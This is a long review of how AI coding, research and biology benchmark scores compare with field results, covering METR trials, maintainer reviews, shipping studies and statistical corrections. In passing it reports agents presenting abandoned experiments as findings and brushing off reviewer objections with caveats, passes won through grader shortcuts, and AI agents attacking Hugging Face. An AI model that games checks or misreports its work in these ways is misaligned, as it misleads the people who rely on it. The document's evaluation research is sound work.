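METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true speed-up. It thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The argument for a lower limit depends on AI having helped most with the tasks developers expected it to speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since developers there were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on average.

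An outside reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers modest support for METR's assumption. TFD estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developers' predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

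TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable part of the sample, which raised the estimated speed-up to 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise, not a correction. The true speed-up could be higher still, because the missing tasks may have larger savings than the sample shows. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, while the largest estimated saving for any developer in the sample was 25%.

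### METR's redesign and its results since

METR responded by listing six approaches: shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay; records of AI use; better questionnaires; trials in which everyone does a set task; more tests of unaided agents; and assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. None solves every problem. Developers assigned to work entirely with or without AI would have much less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would join a study that might take away their AI tools altogether. Set tasks prevent withholding, but they may not resemble the work people would choose.

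METR (2026) first tried a questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They typically said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR is sceptical that the gains were this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

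The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), a trial in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

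This design avoids the main fault of the second trial because everyone has AI and nobody can choose the task. However, it cannot show how working with either model compares with working without AI. For a buyer deciding whether to upgrade from one model to the other, comparing the two is more relevant than comparing either with no AI. METR describes the study as a pilot, and a gain on one optimisation task may not carry over to other research, let alone to ordinary software maintenance.

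### How many cases a study needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether access to the invented model raises the share of bug fixes that reviewers accept at first submission from 50% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group, or arm, is:

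n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. The bracket with the acceptance rates measures how much individual results vary, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small one takes many more cases. Telling 50% from 55% would take about 1,560 cases per arm. Detecting the original ten-point difference at the stricter threshold of 0.005 would take about 650 per arm.

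The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the company randomises whole people, each of whom does 20 tasks, they are not, because a careful engineer's fixes will tend to do better than a careless one's with or without AI. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by a design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

Here m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's tasks. A correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the required sample, to about 750 cases per arm, or 38 people. Giving each person more tasks reduces the number of people needed, but at this correlation the company would still need at least 20 people per arm, however many tasks each of them did.

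Randomising tasks within each person, as METR did, avoids most of this problem. Each engineer works both with and without AI, so differences in general skill largely cancel out, and about 385 cases per arm should be enough if AI helps everyone to a similar degree. However, this design also lets engineers withhold individual tasks. A company can prevent that by taking tasks from its normal queue instead of asking engineers to propose them.

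A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. METR's second trial had more than three times as many tasks as its first, yet METR trusts the result less. The calculation includes only tasks with a recorded outcome, so a company that expects engineers to abandon one task in ten should start with about 430 tasks per arm. It should also check whether engineers abandon more tasks in one arm than in the other.

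### People with AI and an agent on its own

A benchmark score such as 70% is the success rate of an agent working alone. A trial with people measures how their results change when they are allowed to use AI. That change also depends on how well they choose tasks for the AI, how long they take to check its work, and what they do when it fails.

The same score can therefore accompany either a time saving or a slowdown. Suppose a bug takes an engineer 60 minutes to fix by hand, and the agent fixes 70% of such bugs. The engineer spends 10 minutes giving instructions and waiting, and 20 minutes checking the result. When the agent fails, the engineer starts again by hand, which adds an average of 18 minutes (30% of 60). The total is 48 minutes, a saving of 20%. If checking takes 35 minutes instead, the total is 63 minutes, 5% longer than working by hand. These figures are invented, but they show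 how an agent can score well on a benchmark and still cause a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial.

A trial's result also depends on which tasks it includes, because people change what they work on once they have AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer starts writing eight code changes a day along with the same four documents. The old workload took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, a productivity gain of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%.

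The increase in the value of the engineer's work should lie between these two figures if people choose their tasks sensibly. METR's example assumes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, which gives an increase of 41%. When AI makes code changes five times faster, the range is much wider, from 67% for the old tasks to 200% for the new tasks, and value increases by 124%. METR believes its two trials used a mixture of old and new kinds of task, which makes their results harder to interpret.

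To compare a trial with a benchmark, researchers need the same kind of tasks, the same model configuration and the same standard for acceptable work in both. The cleanest way is to add a third arm to the trial, in which the agent attempts the tasks alone and the usual reviewers judge its work without knowing who did it. In preliminary results of this kind from several of Becker and colleagues' projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function of a change right, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that tested only the main function would have counted that work as a success, even though an engineer would have had to finish it.

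The success rate in the third arm can directly calibrate the agent's score, because both are success rates for unaided work. Calibrating a score against time saved is harder, because one model provides only a single pair of numbers. If a model scores 70% and saves 20% of the time, researchers can't work out from that what a score of 80% would save. They would have to test several models with different scores in the same trial, and METR's pilot in November had only two.

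## What field studies have found about benchmark scores

Most field studies of AI start from people's work and have no benchmark score to compare it with. The clearest exception is METR's March 2026 review of solutions to SWE-bench Verified. METR asked maintainers of the software projects whether they would accept solutions that the automated grader had already scored.

### METR's review of SWE-bench solutions

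METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models pass the grader about as often on those 95 as on the full set.

The solutions came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these solutions, 265 of which had passed the grader, and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a change came from a model or a human, although a maintainer might have recognised an old change or a model's style. For each change, the maintainer accepted it or asked for revisions, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable.

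The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR used this figure as a baseline so that models would not be penalized for ordinary disagreement between reviewers. A model whose solutions maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the grader on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged solutions to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing solutions.

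The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR treated the 68% acceptance rate for human changes as exact. That rate comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so it's unclear whether its code is harder for models or its maintainer is stricter.

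METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some solutions had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem. Only some of these rejections count against the score, because the tests were never meant to measure style.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing solutions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing solutions that did not work. Opus 4 hardly raised the acceptance rate, though many of its solutions now failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. It passed the grader almost as often as Sonnet 4.5, with 61 passing solutions in the sample against 63, but under the maintainers' standard its 50% time horizon fell from 39 minutes to 2, while Sonnet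 4.5's fell from about 50 minutes to 8. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but they suggest that the gap between grader and maintainer results for one model is a poor predictor of the gap for another.

METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, accepting any solution the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores still fell by roughly half, so strict reviewing does not explain the original result.

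The grader could also have rejected valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing solutions to 27 tasks and found that the grader had rejected a valid fix for one task. METR did not choose these solutions at random, and even a random sample of this size would be compatible with an error rate of up to 19%. At that rate, the average gap would shrink to about 12 points.

Some conditions of the review put the models at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after the first review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the models are incapable of producing mergeable code. Other conditions favored the models, since maintainers overlooked missing tests and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. The tasks were also small, with human changes averaging about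 17 lines, so the result may not apply to larger tasks.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year less than automated scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn the trend went the other way. The newest model in the review is Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Developers have since replaced the reviewed models several times, so a buyer should not subtract the 24 points from a current model's score.

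### From written code to released software

The maintainers in METR's study judged each change when it was submitted. A company also cares whether the change reaches a product and whether anyone uses that product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal records to help determine when they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

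The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

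The measured gain would have been 180% if the study had counted only commits, but 30% if it had counted releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by noting that AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it and prepare the release, and they have not become faster at either.

They measure how strongly this limits output with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A value of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. Their estimate is 0.25. In the standard formula with two inputs of equal weight, this gives:

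output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output does too. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, and the paper's model has several stages, but the calculation shows why a much better coding score might barely change how much software a team releases.

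Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of these marketplaces. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of them, and a larger share of new applications fail to attract even a modest number of users. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

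The study has limits that matter for a company. It relies mainly on public code, so it misses most software that firms write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the estimates may include gains that AI did not cause. However, the researchers matched developers on their earlier activity and found no sign that adopters' activity was already growing faster than that of other developers.

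*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because part of that increase might have happened without AI, He et al. used staggered difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did, but compared developers within one firm instead of whole firms. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Part of this effect was an immediate jump of about 12%, and the rest grew as developers used the tools more. The estimate of this later growth is less certain because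 productive developers also generate more AI-written code.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The result for older repositories is broadly in line with METR's first developer trial, which found a slowdown on mature projects.

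The company's reviewers could not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

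This makes merging less reliable as a field outcome. In METR's study, a merge meant that a maintainer had read the change and approved it. At this company, a merge in 2026 often meant that a program had checked the change and a person had clicked "approve" or not looked at all. If a field study compared merge rates for an old model and a new one, weaker review could look like better code. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

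He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues reported a larger figure for pull requests, 2.5 times, but they studied a different population and found that AI raised commits most among less active developers.

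Neither study can be used to calibrate a benchmark score, because both measure people working with AI rather than an agent working alone, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used. But both studies show that results depend heavily on which stage of work researchers measure. Chen and Stratton found the same pattern across firms.

### AI-written research judged by the original researchers

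Software can be checked with tests, but in open-ended research someone has to decide which question to pursue and when an answer is good enough. Few benchmarks cover either decision. Agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability extends to a whole research project.

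In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of each of two papers, without the methods or findings. Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agent wrote its own paper on each question, and the original researchers graded it as they would a conference submission. This method avoids contamination because the answers were not online. It also uses graders who had already spent months on the same question.

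The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full internet access. The graders gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw. The agents' failures were in judgement. On the first paper, the agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. They used less than half of their model-use budget.

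The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every version and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In response, the agents added caveats but did not change the research. Both final papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar failures, so a poor match between Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw probably doesn't explain the result. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to each question, and are co-authors of the study.

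There was also no human baseline like METR's 68%. Conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. Scores as low as 1 and 2 from confident graders are unlikely to be bad luck, but with two papers and no baseline, we can't tell how far the agents fell short of a typical researcher.

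Experts were right to doubt the agent's research but underestimated its engineering. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve, but it did not. The agent might therefore be more useful than the two rejections suggest if a company's own staff designed the experiments and the agent ran them.

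### Three hours on METR's tasks and 15 minutes at OpenAI

Developers' own records of AI use can also be compared with benchmark scores. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam examined a chart that OpenAI published in September 2026, showing how often its models completed real research tasks without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Naam estimates from the chart that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. On tasks shorter than that, they succeeded only 86% of the time.

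METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people about three hours. Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the Mythos figure as four hours and puts the real-work figures at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company reports to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

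The contrast suggests that METR's tasks are easier for an agent than ordinary research work. This is plausible because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and results that a program can check. But the two figures come from different companies' models doing different tasks, and Naam concedes that they are not directly comparable.

The two sources may also measure differently how long tasks take people. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the task's field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths describe its own researchers working on code they know, METR's three hours might correspond to as little as 18 minutes of their time, which would remove most of the gap. Naam argues the true gap is far more than tenfold, but his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google use time horizons extrapolated from a general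 capability index, not measured by METR.

The two also define success differently. On METR's tasks, the grader decides whether the model succeeded. OpenAI counts a task against the model if a person intervened, but a busy researcher may intervene to save time when the agent would eventually have finished. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so if they hand over harder tasks as models improve, the success rate could stay flat. This may partly explain why Naam sees little progress in OpenAI's figures between January and July.

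To calibrate the horizon, someone would have to run the same model on METR's tasks and on a random sample of OpenAI's, using the same rules for estimating human time and judging success on both. Until then, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a three-hour horizon means three hours of unsupervised research, but it doesn't justify dividing the horizon by 12.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

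Many biology scores are used to judge whether a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but these tests do not involve handling cells or show whether a beginner would know what to ask.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were split into two groups, both of which could use the internet. One group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the researchers blocked the other group's access to language models. The people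 who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

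The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. The sample-size formula from the software example gives the smallest improvement the trial could reliably detect. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula. AI would have had to triple the success rate, to about 20%, for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

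The intermediate results are more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimates that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

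The chat logs contain a possible explanation for why strong test scores did not lead to finished work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner, but not more accurately. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show careful hand movements.

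Regulators should not treat the trial as proof that AI gives novices no help, because it tested only models from mid-2025 and people with four hours of training in using them. It shows most clearly that a score on written questions cannot replace a trial with people. Finding out whether newer models help novices will require a newer and larger trial.

### Why security has incident records instead of trials

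Hong and colleagues could run their trial because safe tasks can stand in for the dangerous ones. Security researchers can similarly give volunteers a simulated network to attack, with or without AI. But this is still a test, because the network usually has no defenders whose jobs depend on stopping the attack, and its designers put the weaknesses there.

A field trial would mean randomly giving some people AI and asking them to break into other people's computers. That would be illegal and harmful, and criminals would not enrol or report their results honestly. Withholding protection from randomly chosen companies to see which ones get attacked would also be unacceptably harmful.

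Records of real incidents can fill part of the gap. One well-documented break-in proves that an attack is possible outside a simulation. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they showed that such agents can succeed beyond practice networks. Records can also reveal methods that test designers had not thought of.

Incident registers cannot supply a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. If a register lists 20 AI-assisted break-ins one year and 40 the next, the models might have become twice as effective, attackers might have tried twice as often, or investigators might have become better at recognising AI involvement. Victims may also keep an attack secret, and those who report it often can't tell which model the attacker used or what a human did. An auditor therefore could not use such a register to check whether a model that scores 70%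 on simulated attacks also succeeds in 70% of real ones.

Defensive work is easier to study. A company can use a model to look for flaws in its own software and have engineers check each finding without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. The share of reports that engineers confirm and repair is a field outcome, and random assignment would be legal and useful. Such a study would calibrate claims about finding flaws, but not about exploiting them against an active defender.

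### How large the gaps are, and in which direction

The studies differ in how closely their two measures match.

| Study | Test result or early stage | Field result or later stage | What both have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 58% of tasks passed | About 33% mergeable, after adjustment | The same solutions |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits up 180% | Releases up 30% | The same developers |
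| Kirgis and colleagues | All engineering completed | Papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 | The same agent and projects |
| Naam | Three hours at 80% success | About 15 minutes | Only the 80% |
| Hong and colleagues | Models beat experts on written tests | 5.2% of novices succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | The subject |

Only METR had the same answers judged by both standards, so its 24-point gap is the only figure here that measures how far a benchmark score is from a field outcome. The drop from 180% to 30% is larger but compares two kinds of output. The 12-fold ratio between the time horizons looks larger still but is the least reliable figure, because almost everything differs between the two measurements.

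In all five comparisons, success in the field was lower than the test or the early stage suggested. The study designs partly explain this agreement. METR's maintainers read 265 solutions that had passed and only 31 that had failed, so they had far more chances to find undeserved passes than undeserved failures.

Scores can also understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 78% in a different harness, and 95% after the Princeton team corrected the grading. Scoring a single attempt also leaves out what a person can add. METR's merge rate counts a rejected solution as a failure, even though it may still save an hour if an engineer can repair it in ten minutes.

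Field studies may understate the benefit if they end too early. Three months after developers adopted AI at the company He and colleagues studied, their output was 1.51 times its earlier level, and after nine months it was 1.99 times. Some of that growth may come from better models or changes in the company. But Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks, and METR's models had one attempt, so neither study could have detected a gain that takes most of a year to appear.

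## Correcting a score with field results

METR's review of SWE-bench solutions showed how much some benchmark scores differed from maintainers' decisions about whether to accept the work. A company can use the same kind of evidence to estimate from a model's score how much of the model's work the company's engineers would accept.

### From a pass rate to an accepted share

The company gives reviewers some answers that passed the automated grader and some that failed, then combines the results:

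accepted share = pass rate × acceptance among passes + fail rate × acceptance among failures

In the invented example, the released configuration passed 58% of the 400 tasks. Suppose engineers review 150 of the 232 passes and 50 of the 168 failures, both chosen at random, without knowing how the grader scored them. They accept 84 of the passes (56%) and two of the failures (4%):

0.58 × 0.56 + 0.42 × 0.04 = 0.342

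The engineers would therefore accept about 34% of the model's fixes.

As with the sampled logs, the margin of error combines two variances. The first comes from reviewing only half of the fixes, and 0.353 and 0.702 are the shares of passes and failures that nobody reviewed:

0.58² × (0.56 × 0.44 / 150) × 0.353 + 0.42² × (0.04 × 0.96 / 50) × 0.702 = 0.00029

The second comes from the limited number of tasks. It is 0.342 × 0.658 / 400, or 0.00056. The square root of the sum is 0.029, so the 95% margin is about 6 points. Reviewing the other 200 fixes would only reduce the margin to 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the number of tasks.

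Lowering the pass rate to account for shortcuts found in the logs before applying the formula is a mistake, because it can count the same fixes twice. Suppose 8% of the passes used shortcuts and the engineers rejected all of them. The 56% already includes those rejections, so also counting those fixes as failures would count them twice and give a corrected score of 32%. The logs can still help explain why engineers rejected so many passing fixes.

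Neither method reliably catches a fix that the model reproduced from its training data, so the company should also test the model on new bugs.

### Comparing the model with good human work

Reviewers also reject some good work, so METR divided its merge rates by the rate for human changes. If the engineers in the invented example accept 70% of human fixes known to be good, the model's 34% is 49% of the human baseline.

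A manager who wants to know how many fixes will get through review should use 34%, because the division does not change how strictly the engineers review. The 49% is for comparing the model's work with good human work under equally strict review.

Reviewers can disagree considerably. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation and agreed with one another 71% of the time. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that the work was bad.

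It is also tempting to read the 49% as the share of the model's fixes that are truly good. This is correct only if reviewers accept good AI work as often as good human work and never accept a bad fix. If they accept 10% of bad fixes, the share is lower:

(0.342 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.40

The company could estimate that 10% by including some deliberately faulty fixes in the review.

The baseline adds its own uncertainty. If the 70% comes from 35 acceptances out of 50 human fixes, the margin of error on the 49% is about 12 points, compared with 8 if we treat the 70% as exact.

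### When the company's work differs from the benchmark

The 34% applies to the benchmark's mix of tasks. Suppose 80 of the 400 invented reports actually ask for new features, and feature work makes up a much larger share of the company's work than of the benchmark.

| Type of task | Share of benchmark | Share of company's work | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| New features | 20% | 60% | 30% |

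Weighting the pass rates by the benchmark's mix gives the original 58%. Weighting them by the company's mix gives 44%:

0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.44

With the same acceptance rates as before, the accepted share falls from 34% to about 27%:

0.44 × 0.56 + 0.56 × 0.04 = 0.269

The weak point is the assumption that acceptance rates stay the same. Only 24 of the 232 passes are new features, so a random sample of 150 passes would include only about 16 of them. If engineers accept 40% of passing features instead of 56%, the company's accepted share is about 24%. Sixteen reviews are too few to distinguish 40% from 56%. A company that knows its own mix beforehand should have its engineers review more features than a random sample would include, and calculate the acceptance rate for each type separately.

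The gap between test scores and performance in real use can change direction with task difficulty. Caban cites a study of customer-service agents that compared simulated customers with real people. The simulations understated the agents' performance on challenging tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. An average correction from such a study could be close to zero, yet wrong for every company whose tasks are mostly hard or mostly moderate.

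### Combining many cheap grades with a few reviews

Each comparison in *GDPval* took experts over an hour on average. An automated grader trained to imitate them was faster and cheaper. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for using such a grader without trusting it. It combines cheap grades on many cases with expert decisions on a few. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

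estimate = λ × (average cheap grade of the unreviewed cases) + average over the reviewed cases of (expert decision − λ × cheap grade)

The first term uses the cheap grades, and the second corrects for their error, measured on the cases that have both a cheap grade and an expert decision. The number λ sets the weight of the cheap grades. At λ = 0, the formula is just the average of the expert decisions.

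Suppose, again with invented figures, that the invented model attempts 2,000 new bugs and an AI reviewer judges all the fixes. Engineers then judge a random sample of 200. The AI reviewer approves 104 of those 200, and the engineers accept 60 of the 104 and two of the other 96. In total, the engineers accept 62 of the 200, or 31%, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. The AI reviewer approves 50% of the 1,800 fixes that the engineers didn't judge.

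With λ = 0.5, the estimate is:

0.5 × 0.50 + (0.31 − 0.5 × 0.52) = 0.30

The margin falls to 5.3 points, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 100 more engineer reviews. With λ = 1, the estimate is 29% and the margin is still 6.4 points, because the AI reviewer makes too many mistakes to be given full weight. A good choice of λ makes the result at least as precise as using the engineer reviews alone.

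The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap grader is badly biased, but only if the reviewed and unreviewed cases come from the same population and the cases for expert review are chosen at random. If the engineers chose to review the fixes that seemed doubtful, the second term would apply a correction based on doubtful fixes to all fixes.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people judge next. This assumption rules out some sensible ways of saving effort, such as sending engineers to wherever the last batch went badly. A company that does this needs one of the newer versions of the method, which allow for such choices.

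### When the reviewed cases are not a random sample

Engineers may skip long or tedious fixes even if the company selects the sample at random. Suppose half of the model's fixes are short and half are long, and engineers would accept 50% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, or 35% overall. If they review 80% of the short fixes but only 20% of the long ones, they will accept 44% of the fixes they review.

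The company can correct this in two ways. It can build a model that predicts acceptance from a fix's features, then average the predictions over all the fixes. Or it can weight the reviewed fixes to match the full set, in this case by counting each long fix four times as much as a short one.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two:

estimate = average prediction over all fixes + weighted average over the reviewed fixes of (expert decision − prediction)

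This estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. Suppose the prediction model is poor and predicts 40% for every fix, but the weights are right. Expert decisions average 10 points above the prediction for short fixes and 20 below for long ones, so the second term is −5 points and the estimate is 35%. If the predictions are right but the company forgets the weights, the second term is zero and the estimate is again 35%. If both are wrong, the estimate goes back to 44%.

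Guerdan and colleagues developed the method for human ratings of qualities such as safety and helpfulness. To improve the predictions, they asked a language model to rate each answer as a person with particular characteristics would. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, their confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger sampling bias than intervals from standard prediction-powered methods did. The right answer was known in these tests, but a company would not have it.

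The method also assumes that two fixes with the same recorded features have the same chance of acceptance, whether or not they are in the reviewed sample. If engineers skip fixes for a reason nobody recorded, such as dreading a certain part of the code, the bias remains. The method also needs some reviews of every kind of case. In METR's second developer trial, some developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If no such tasks remain in the data, reweighting can't correct for their absence.

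### Predicting the field result from other models' scores

All these corrections need a field study of the model in question. To avoid that, researchers could collect the scores and field results of several earlier models and fit a line:

field result = a + b × score

They could then put a new model's score into the equation. The trouble is that few models have both numbers. METR's review had five.

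Suppose five invented models score 40, 50, 55, 60 and 65 on a benchmark, and their field results are typically 4 points from the best line. A new model scores 75. The 95% margin for its field result is:

3.18 × 4 × √(1 + 1/5 + 21²/370) ≈ 20 points

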